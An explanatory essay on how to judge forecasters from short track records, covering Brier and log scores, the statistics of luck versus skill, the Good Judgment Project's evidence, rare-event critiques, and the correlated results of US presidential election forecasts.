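# Judging forecasting skill from short track records during unusual periods

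## How forecasts are scored and how much luck is in a score

A forecaster's track record consists of their past forecasts whose outcomes are now known, together with the scores. People use track records to decide whom to believe about elections, recessions and epidemics, and in the 2020s they have begun to use them for artificial intelligence. Typically, two forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance over the next decade. Both have answered the same few dozen questions over the past three years, and one has the better score. Someone planning for the decade must decide how much weight to give that lead. A lead over a few dozen questions can easily come from luck. The answer also depends on what kind of years those three were, because skill at forecasting a financial crisis, a pandemic or a burst of technical progress may not carry over to other times.

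### Scoring rules

A forecast can be scored once its question has been resolved, meaning that someone has settled the outcome by rules fixed beforehand. "Will US output grow by more than 2% next year, on the government's first estimate?" can be resolved this way, but "Will AI change everything?" is too vague. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier proposed the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The original version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" together and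 so ran from 0 to 2, which is why some published scores are twice as high as others for the same forecasts.

The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With the sign flipped, lower is again better. Here is how both rules treat two forecasters, one of whom says 80% and the other 90%:

| | Says 80% | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|
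| Brier score if the event happens | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Log score if the event happens | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Log score if it does not | 1.61 | 2.30 |

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 90%. The overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score when the event happens, which is four times out of five, and the worse score when it doesn't. On average, the accurate forecaster scores 0.16 and the overconfident one 0.17 (lower is better), so an error of ten percentage points worsens the average score by 0.01.

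Both rules reward honest forecasts. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which rearranges to p(1−p) + (q−p)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, so the forecaster controls only the second, which is zero when q equals p. Statisticians call such rules proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a proper rule as one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and a strictly proper rule as one under which no other report does as well.

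A prize for first place can reward forecasters for gambling instead of giving their real probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that players in second or third place with a few football matches left do better to gamble. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. A contest win is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same score from someone who had no reason to gamble.

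The choice between the two rules matters most for unlikely events. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score whatever the true probability, whereas the log score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily, and anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Averaged Brier scores are a poor measure of who is good at judging rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, half of them coin tosses and half with a 5% chance of Yes. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another forecaster, who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, looks better, with an overall score of about 0.10.

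Calibration is a separate property. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Uninformative forecasts can also be calibrated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecast is more useful, but it looks miscalibrated because one in five of its 10% predictions came true. It still gets the better Brier score, with squared errors that add up to 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the uniform forecast.

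### Why forecasters must answer the same questions

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay by a researcher at the forecasting platform Metaculus, explains why a Brier score of 0.085 means little on its own, although it sounds excellent. Even an ideal forecaster would score 0.085 on questions whose true probabilities are all about 91% or 9%, so the score may only show that the questions were easy.

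A score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made, such as "no change" or the long-run frequency of the event. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, defines skill as accuracy relative to such a baseline, because forecasts sometimes improve only when the weather becomes easier to forecast. In Brier's own example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained three times. On the modern scale the forecaster scored 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster removed a little over half of the baseline's error.

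Dividing by a baseline does not make scores from different sets of questions comparable, however. MacKay considers several such adjustments and concludes that no fair comparison exists between tournaments with different events. The time horizon alone can affect scores more than differences in skill do. Entropic Thoughts' *Brier Score*, a personal web page with admittedly rough figures, lists 0.18 as typical for enthusiastic amateurs on questions that resolve within a month, and 0.30 for the best forecasters on questions more than a year out. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes two of the corrections that tournament organisers now use. One is a Brier score adjusted by an estimate of each question's difficulty. The other is the Metaculus peer score, which compares the logarithm of a forecaster's probability with the average logarithm for everyone else on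 the same question. The adjusted Brier score needs a good estimate of difficulty, and the peer score depends on who else forecast the question.

The cleanest way to compare two forecasters is to count only the questions that both answered, which can change their ranking considerably. In a 2024 tournament for AI forecasting programs, Metaculus found that one program ranked 40th on the general leaderboard but first on the questions that both it and a panel of professional forecasters had answered. Much of the difference came from one question that the professionals never faced, where the program gave a 1% chance to a song that went on to win a music award. Metaculus attributed the changes in rank more generally to noise.

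Shared questions also make the comparison far more precise. In the earlier example, two forecasters say 80% and 90% about events that happen 80% of the time. Each one's score depends heavily on the outcome, but on a shared question the two scores move together. The overconfident forecaster scores 0.03 better if the event happens and 0.17 worse if it doesn't, so the variance of the difference is 0.0064. If the two answered separate questions of the same kind, the variance would be 0.16, and the comparison would need 25 times as many questions for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends paired comparison for this reason. Two models tend to do badly on the same questions, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared difficulty.

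Even then, a record can mislead while some of the questions are still open. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions of the form "Will X occur before 2034?", each with a true chance of 20%. After one year, about two of the events will have occurred, and no question can have resolved No, because the deadline is years away. A forecaster who said 50% to everything will lead one who said 20% until the deadline. Metaculus deals with this by counting a question only when its scheduled date has passed. Forecasts about AI often take this form ("by 2030"), and a tally taken before the deadline favours whoever expected things to happen soon.

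### How much of a score is luck

The size of the luck follows from a short calculation. Take a question with true probability p, and let X be the outcome, 1 or 0. One forecaster says p and a rival says p + d. The score difference, the rival's Brier score minus the accurate forecaster's, is

(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X).

On average X equals p, so the last term averages to zero and the rival's expected penalty is d² per question. But X has variance p(1−p), so the score difference on a single question has variance 4d²p(1−p). For p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so luck on one question is ten times as large as the penalty. When the score difference is averaged over n independent questions, its expected value stays at d² and its standard deviation is divided by the square root of n.

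Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. By convention researchers want 80% power with a test at the 5% level, meaning a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when no difference exists. Miller gives the standard formula: the number of questions equals (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, times the variance of the difference, divided by the square of the difference. Here the difference is d² and the variance is 4d²p(1−p), so

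n ≈ 31.4 p(1−p) / d².

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this comes to about 785 questions. If the rival is off by 20 points, about 196 are enough, and if the rival is off by 5 points, it takes about 3,140. For the same d, it takes fewer questions when the probabilities are further from 50%, about 280 at p = 0.9. A typical forecasting tournament has between 50 and 100 questions.

The true probability p of a real question is never known, so researchers check this kind of reasoning in simulations, where they can set p themselves. Nikos Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, drew true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, drew outcomes from them, and compared a perfect forecaster with several noisy ones. The noise was a random shift in the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), so a forecast near 50% moved by more percentage points than one near 99%. Bosse used the log score, repeated the contest a thousand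 times, and applied a paired t-test, a standard test of whether an average difference is zero. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the test detected the difference less than half the time. At noise level 0.5, a forecaster's probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, yet this forecaster beat the perfect one in about 24% of contests with 50 questions. A forecaster with twice that noise level still won about 8% of the time.

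The formula agrees well with these results. With a noise level of 0.5, the Brier calculation gives the noisy forecaster about a 24% chance of winning over 50 questions, and 80% power requires somewhat more than 800 questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) provides a second check, using a simulation of 100 questions with true probabilities spread from 5% to 95%. A perfect forecaster had a 73% chance of beating one who was off by 5 points and an 87% chance of beating one who was off by 10 points. The formula predicts 73% and 89%.

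Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, remove this luck by using simulated worlds. They pause a simulated city, strategy game or epidemic, ask language models for probabilities about its future, and then replay the world from the same point, typically 1,000 times with different random numbers. They treat the share of replays in which an event occurs as its true probability and score each model by the squared distance from it, which is d². The models get only a written report of the world, so some of that distance reflects missing information. Real events can't be replayed, so a forecaster's score on them always combines d² with noise.

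### Probably better, and better at the 5% level

Two different standards of proof are easy to confuse. One asks which forecaster is more likely to be the better one. The other asks whether the lead is too large to put down to chance at the 5% level. The same number of questions can be plenty for the former and hopeless for the latter. For p = 0.5 and a rival who is off by 10 points, the normal approximation gives:

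| Independent questions | Chance that the accurate forecaster is ahead | Chance that the lead is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 7% |
| 50 | 76% | 11% |
| 100 | 84% | 17% |
| 400 | 98% | 52% |
| 785 | over 99% | 80% |

Someone who must choose between two forecasters and knows only their scores should choose the one who is ahead, even if the lead is not statistically significant, because it is still modest evidence of greater skill. If one forecaster is accurate and the other is off by 10 points, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the leader after 100 questions is the accurate one. With a gap of 5 points, the odds are only a little better than 2 to 1. Good independent reasons to trust the other forecaster, such as a better understanding of the subject, can easily offset evidence of this strength. At 100 questions, the significance test misses a 10-point gap five times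 out of six, so a lead that fails the test does not show that the two are equally skilled.

A gap in skill that is too small to detect with 100 questions can still matter. A Brier score difference of 0.01 looks small against typical scores of around 0.2, but people who use forecasts act on the probabilities, and the difference between a 10% and a 20% chance of a catastrophe may decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

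MacKay gives a test that works for real forecasters, whose true errors are unknown. If two people's probabilities typically differ by δ, the gap between their average Brier scores over n questions has a standard deviation from luck of at most δ/√n. With 100 questions and a typical difference of 0.1, that is at most 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is hard to explain by luck. MacKay won the York mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, beating a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

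All of this assumes that someone picked the two forecasters before seeing their scores. People usually notice forecasters because they did well, which makes a good score much less informative. Aldous simulated a tournament of 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same scores, while a few of the many mediocre contestants had errors that happened to be in the direction of the actual outcomes. The result depends on the set-up. Winners came more often from the top of the field when even the best contestants had typical errors of 15 points, and Aldous concedes that the model ignores the similar mistakes real contestants make because they share evidence. With many competitors,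 though, the top score is partly due to luck, and 100 questions are too few to prevent that.

### Independent questions and a constant regime

The figure of 785 assumes that the questions are independent. State results in a US presidential election, for example, are not. It also assumes that the regime stays constant. A regime is a stretch of time in which the process that produces the outcomes stays roughly the same. For example, the economy responds to interest rates in its usual way, or a virus spreads at its usual rate. An abnormal period is one whose regime differs sharply from what came before it or may come after. People who forecast US output faced one in 2020. In the formula, d is a forecaster's error under one regime, and the calculation doesn't show that d will be the same under the next.

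Brier's rain example shows the problem on a small scale. Three of the ten occasions brought rain. A forecaster who said 20% every time, because that was the long-run frequency, would have scored 0.22 on the modern scale. One who sensed a wet spell and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, without distinguishing between the occasions. Brier rightly thought this credit was deserved. But in a more unusual spell, with rain on 60% of days instead of the usual 20%, a forecaster who always said 60% would score 0.24 and one who always said 20% would score 0.40, a huge gap by the standards above. A significance test that counted every day as a separate success would find the difference significant within a few weeks. Yet the whole gap would come from one judgement about the spell, which might have been insight or a habit of predicting rain.

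Adding more questions from the same period does not help with this. Paleka and colleagues note that an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic affects almost all questions about the real world, and they recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. Pooling those periods into one average brings back part of the problem, because the average leans toward whichever regime supplied the most forecasts, as the weather scientists' working group warns. A score pooled over ten calm years and one crisis mostly measures performance in calm years. A record from 2020 to 2022 comes almost entirely from the pandemic and its aftermath, however many questions it contains.

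## The Good Judgment Project: forecasters who stayed good

A hundred questions rarely separate two forecasters of similar skill. But some forecasters differ a great deal, and a record of a year or two can help tell them apart. The best evidence comes from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project and found that people who forecast well in one year usually forecast well in the next.

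### The tournament

IARPA wanted more accurate probabilities from intelligence analysts, so it asked five university teams to collect forecasts from volunteers and combine them as accurately as they could. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describe the Good Judgment Project's first two years. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. Their average age was 36, and 83% were men. The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of training, or to none. Some worked alone and others in teams of about 15.

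IARPA chose the 199 questions, so the researchers could not favour topics that suited their volunteers. One question asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, and another asked whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, and anyone who answered at least 25 in a season received a fixed payment, whatever their accuracy. Leaderboards showed the best scores.

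The project used Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53, and the average participant scored 0.30. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. At the end of the season, the project ranked its forecasters, named the top 2% superforecasters, and put them in elite teams for the following year.

The comparison groups were an official control group, the rival universities, and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts with classified information traded on the same kinds of questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the project's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than these groups' scores on more than 400 questions over four years. But those margins are for the project's combined forecasts. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers,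 Tetlock and colleagues credit the win to finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best together, and combining forecasts with new algorithms. Only the first of these depends on individual track records, so following the same people over time is a better test of individual skill.

### How much of a lead lasts

Mellers and colleagues ran such a test on the 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. After the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had attempted 15 of them on average, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst and compared the two groups on the remaining questions. The early leaders stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the same people do well across questions, was 0.88. It would be close to zero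 if scores were all luck. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others.

Two other figures are better known. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy in consecutive years was about 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, takes both from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's popular book about the project. Neither figure appears in the paper by Mellers and colleagues.

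The correlation of 0.65 between years can be used to discount a forecaster's record. If each year's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, is the sum of constant skill and luck that is independent from year to year, then the correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. The best estimate of someone's skill is their lead multiplied by that share, so a forecaster who finishes 2 standard deviations above average should finish about 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 above average next year. The score is expected to fall even if the forecaster is just as skilled, because some of the first year's lead was luck, which can't be expected to repeat. Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean, and they call the correction shrinkage because it moves the estimate of skill toward the group average.

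If scores follow a bell curve, next year's result will scatter around the predicted 1.3 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.65²), or 0.76. This forecaster then has roughly a 4% chance of falling below average and an 18% chance of being at least 2 standard deviations above average again.

Shorter records need more shrinkage. Under the same assumptions, the weight that a record of n questions deserves is n/(n + k), where k is the number of questions at which skill and luck contribute equally. The participants studied by Mellers and colleagues answered 121 questions on average over two years, or about 60 a year. If a 60-question record deserves a weight of 0.65, then k is about 32, which gives these rough figures:

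| Independent questions answered | Weight on the record | Expected later lead, after a lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 120 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| 240 | 0.88 | 1.8 |

The weights apply to a group that varies as much in skill as these volunteers. Among professionals of nearly equal skill, luck accounts for more of the variation in scores, so k is larger and every record gets less weight.

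A 70% repeat rate is too high for a year-to-year correlation of 0.65. With that correlation and bell-shaped scores, only about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. That is far more than the 2% expected from luck alone, but a 70% repeat rate would take a correlation of about 0.95. The project likely raised the rate by helping the people it selected. Superforecasters spent the next year in teams with one another, and the project's own experiments showed that people forecast better in teams than alone. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters avoided regression to the mean two years in a row, which is hard to explain by selection alone. The rule for keeping the status may also have been easier to meet than a fresh top-2% finish.

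So 0.65 is the safer number for judging someone from their record. It might still be somewhat too high, because forecasters who had training or a good team in one year often kept those advantages in the next, which would raise the correlation. Kokotajlo suspects it is too low, because the forecasters were volunteers whose jobs and families sometimes got in the way. Mellers and colleagues left the elite teams out of their analysis and still found that early leaders stayed ahead, so the main result doesn't depend on those teams.

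### Separating skill from easy questions and late answers

Choosing easy questions can make a forecaster's raw average score better than their skill warrants. Mellers and colleagues corrected for this by standardising the scores on each question, subtracting the average score of the people who answered it and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts hard and easy questions on the same scale, but treats them as equally informative about skill.

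Item response models, which psychologists developed for educational tests, drop that assumption. They estimate the skill of every person and the properties of every question at the same time. In a common version, the probability that someone with skill θ answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates skilled people from unskilled ones. Take a question of average difficulty, b = 0, with skill measured in standard deviations from the average. If a = 2, someone one standard deviation above average has an 88% chance of a correct answer and someone one standard deviation below has a 12% chance. If a = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. An answer to the first question shows much more about a person, so the model gives it more weight. Forecasts are probabilities and not simply right or wrong,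 so researchers who apply these models to forecasting use Brier scores in place of correct answers, after a transformation that makes the scores roughly bell-shaped.

Comparisons of forecasters also need to correct for timing, because forecasting becomes easier as the deadline approaches, when news arrives and some outcomes become impossible. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and found that average accuracy rose steadily over the last 12 weeks before a question resolved. Someone who always answers in the final week will have a better raw average than an equally skilled person who answers in the first. The paper's item response model accounts for the time remaining, and its skill estimates worked better than the simpler measures used in many earlier studies. Psychological tests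 that people took before they started forecasting were useful while records were short, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results accumulated.

Item response models estimate a question's difficulty from how the participants did on it, so if nearly everyone misses a surprise, the question is rated as hard and hardly lowers anyone's estimated skill. In their standard form, these models also give each person a single skill level for all questions. That assumption is doubtful when the regime changes, since the best forecasters in a calm period may not be the best in a crisis.

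Practitioners generally want about 100 questions before they trust a record. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and choose the top 2%. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, published by Telling the Future, a participant in the project estimates that distinguishing consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes on the order of 100 questions.

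That is consistent with the power formula, which required 785 questions for a gap of ten percentage points, because the gap here is much larger. According to Kokotajlo, the best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.14, while the average participant over the two years scored 0.30. On the modern scale that is a difference of 0.08. If the better forecaster's probabilities were exactly right, the other's would have to be off by about 28 points, and the power formula then gives 98 questions. So 100 questions are enough to tell an excellent forecaster from an ordinary one, but not to rank excellent forecasters against each other.

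### Choosing the best of thousands

When winners are selected from a large group, their scores overstate their skill. If 2,000 forecasters all had the same skill, the best of them would still finish about 3.4 standard deviations above average by luck alone, and the top 2% would average about 2.4. Real forecasters differ in skill, so some of the winners' lead is real. With a correlation of 0.65 between seasons, a top 2% that averages 2.4 in the season that selects it should average about 1.6 in the next. The other 0.8 was luck that helped get them selected.

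Shrinkage corrects for this as long as luck affects everyone's score equally. In Aldous's simulated tournament, luck affected weaker forecasters' scores more, which is why a mediocre one so often won. In that case, the correction for a first-place finish should be larger than the simple formula gives.

The Good Judgment Project promoted each year's top performers on the assumption that a high score was strong evidence of ability. Aldous thinks this assumption deserves scrutiny, and that if selection worked less well than the project believed, its training deserves more of the credit. The top performers' continued success supports the assumption fairly well, because people who had only been lucky would have fallen back to the average. But it justifies confidence in the top group as a whole much more than in whoever came first.

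### What the tournament left untested

All of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within months, over four consecutive years. Year-to-year correlations compare neighbouring seasons on the same website, with similar questions and largely the same state of world politics. The consistency that Mellers and colleagues found across regions and question types makes it more plausible that the skill is general. Kokotajlo also argues that the best forecasters' habits look like general methods for finding the truth rather than tricks that suit short questions about geopolitics. But nobody tested whether the ranking would hold after a sudden change in the world. Success doesn't always carry over between tournaments either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions a later tournament, CSET Foretell, in which another team's relative Brier score was four times better than the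 "top forecasters" team's.

The questions also left out very unlikely events, because IARPA picked ones whose outcomes its question writers thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. In 2022, Nassim Taleb, known for writing about rare and extreme events, and his co-authors criticized the superforecasting research for this. They were concerned about systemic risk from quantities such as the death tolls of wars and pandemics, where a few extreme cases can cause most of the harm. They called the research a "masquerade" that tried to estimate the chances of extreme outcomes through "sports-like" tournaments, and argued that such estimates need extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for very large deviations. If they are right, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions may have no skill at forecasting the events that matter most.

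Tetlock and colleagues replied that they never meant to estimate extreme risks. The tournament was supposed to help analysts with questions that resolve soon, and they compared Taleb's complaint to dismissing a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away. They also argued that anyone who wants precautions against catastrophe needs probabilities. Taleb and co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and sorting those from the serious ones requires judging how likely each one is. Tetlock and colleagues drew illustrative curves for superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. When both groups catch half of the real threats, superforecasters give false alarms in 16% of the harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%.

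On the value of the tournament, the reply is persuasive. On track records, its concession is more important. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody had tested where that happens. (The 2022 tournament on existential risk, which a later section covers, was an early attempt to find out.)

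Scores are unreliable for rare events. If 100 independent questions each have a 1% chance of Yes, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time beats one who correctly said 1%. Forecasters who underestimate disasters therefore score better over a long run of calm years.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Long-range forecasts are hard to study because their outcomes take years to arrive, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that old ones are often too imprecise to score. In their book, Tetlock and Gardner saw no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. Tetlock had found earlier that experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out.

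*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for some forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change. The researchers chose these topics to give forecasters a fair chance, since nuclear status and borders change slowly and some countries are clearly more likely to change than others.

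On nuclear weapons, people who had worked on the subject professionally scored 0.034 on average on the modern Brier scale, against 0.057 for the others. The experts also beat a baseline that used the actual frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the experts had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, and as forecasts got longer, errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

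The result for nuclear weapons is statistically significant at well below the 1% level, but the test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as if they were independent. Only ten of them resolved Yes, five for Pakistan and the other five for India and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan's tests followed India's, so even those two are hardly separate events. The effective number of questions, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry the same information, is therefore far below 126.

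The study also tests subject knowledge rather than past accuracy. It shows that some experts could forecast further ahead than other educated people on one topic, but not whether people with the best short-range records would also be the best over 25 years.

The same forecasters gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts got the better average score, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. They recommend the log score for such questions because it penalizes tiny probabilities for events that happen, and they say their own evidence comes from "easy questions in a placid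 period of history".

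## US presidential election forecasters: a few correlated events

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project answered about 60 questions a year, while people who forecast US presidential elections get one election every four years. Yet a couple of accurate forecasts can make them famous. *Don't trust the election forecasts* (Grimmer, 2024) traces the popularity of these forecasts to Nate Silver, founder of the website FiveThirtyEight (now 538), who accurately predicted the 2008 and 2012 elections.

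*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long it would take to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. It assumes, in the forecaster's favour, that skill never changes, that each election is independent of the last, and that the rival, a pundit who flips a coin, has none of the forecaster's information.

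FiveThirtyEight picked the right winner in 75% of the four elections from 2008 to 2020. After one election, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, who is right half the time, and a 12.5% chance of being behind. Otherwise they are tied. After four elections, the chance of being ahead is 66%. It reaches 95% only after 24 elections, or 96 years. A forecaster who is right 85% of the time needs 12 elections to reach 95%, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

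Grimmer and colleagues treat that 95% as the usual standard of statistical significance, but a 95% chance of being ahead is easier to reach than a significant lead. By the power formula used earlier for pairs of forecasters, it takes about 55 elections to have an 80% chance of a significant lead over the coin-flipper.

Probabilities carry more information than picks, but they don't shorten the wait much when the rival is any good. Suppose every election has a favourite with an 89% chance of winning, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. An ideal forecaster says 89% each time, and a rival always gives some lower number. The paper reports how long the ideal forecaster needs for a 95% chance of having the better Brier score:

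| Rival's probability for the favourite | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28 |
| 65% | 72 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 80% | 492 |
| 85% | 2,588 |

The last row is so long because the ideal forecaster beats the 85% rival only if favourites have won more than 87% of the elections so far. The true rate is 89%, and even after 100 elections luck typically moves the observed rate by about three points. (The paper says that average absolute error gives the same results, which looks like a mistake. On that measure the 89% forecaster leads whenever favourites win more than half the time, so three elections would do. But absolute error is not a proper score, and someone who always said 100% would do better still.)

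### Why 50 states are not 50 results

A candidate needs a majority of electoral votes to win the presidency, and most states give all of theirs to the candidate who wins the state. Forecasters therefore publish a probability for every state. Four elections produce about 200 state results, but results from the same election are correlated.

Forecasters tend to be right or wrong in many states at once. When polls overestimate a candidate, they generally do so everywhere, according to 538's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away from a blowout* (2024). A week before the 2024 election, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were less than four points apart in each of seven swing states. A repeat of the 2020 polling error would have given Trump all seven, and an equal error in the other direction would have given them all to Harris. In its final averages, 538 (2024) had Harris ahead by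 1.0 point in Wisconsin and Michigan and by 0.2 in Pennsylvania, with Trump leading in the other four. Trump won all seven. Split Ticket (2024), another forecasting site, also called four of the seven correctly, and a sweep by one candidate was the most likely outcome in its model. The three misses came largely from one polling error, so they were not three independent failures.

In *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) used polls, economic data and election betting prices to estimate how voters' preferences moved in each state during the 2024 campaign. Two shared patterns accounted for 94% of the variation. In late October their model gave Trump an 84.2% chance of winning. When they kept every state's probability the same but removed the correlations between states, Trump's chance rose to 96.8%, because Harris would then have needed several separate upsets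 instead of one shift in her favour.

Grimmer and colleagues give a simple formula for how correlation limits what state results can show. Suppose a forecaster has the same chance of being right in every state. Let N be the number of states, T the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and ρ the correlation between being right in one state and being right in another in the same year. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

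σ²(1−ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

The term σ²(1−ρ)/(NT) comes from luck specific to each state and shrinks with every extra state or election. The term σ²ρ/T comes from luck that all the states share in a given year. It does not depend on the number of states, so only more elections can reduce it.

The formula can be turned into an effective number of questions. If the results were independent, n of them would give a variance of σ²/n. Putting the two terms over a common denominator gives σ²(1 + (N−1)ρ)/(NT), so the effective number is

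NT / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

With 50 states, 4 elections and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent results is 200/25.5, or about 8. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. At ρ = 0.1 the 200 results would count as 34, and at ρ = 1 they would count as 4, one per election. However large N becomes, the effective number cannot exceed T/ρ, which is 8 in the example, so scoring every county would add almost nothing. In practice counties are probably more correlated than states, which lowers the limit further. Questions about AI progress have the same problem when many of them depend on one trend.

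The same algebra applies to the score difference between two forecasters. If one forecasts Republicans two points higher than the other does in every state, a single national polling error determines who scores better in nearly all the states.

Real states also differ in how hard they are to predict. Elliott Morris, who ran 538's forecasts, points out that a monkey guessing at random doesn't know that Wyoming always votes Republican and Connecticut Democratic. Any serious forecaster therefore easily beats random guessing on state results. Morris suggests using each state's previous result as the baseline, which is much harder to beat.

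To allow for these differences, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, simulated thousands of years of elections from it, and compared the true model's forecasts with those of four rivals. Distinguishing the true model from a rival took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, using state-level Brier scores, and far longer using the error in predicted electoral votes. For *The Economist*'s model, it took 21 elections using state results but more than 1,000 using the average absolute error in electoral votes. State results therefore help a good deal, but the comparison still takes decades. They also measure a slightly different skill. A forecaster can be better on the average state and worse at predicting the president, because a few large, close states decide the election.

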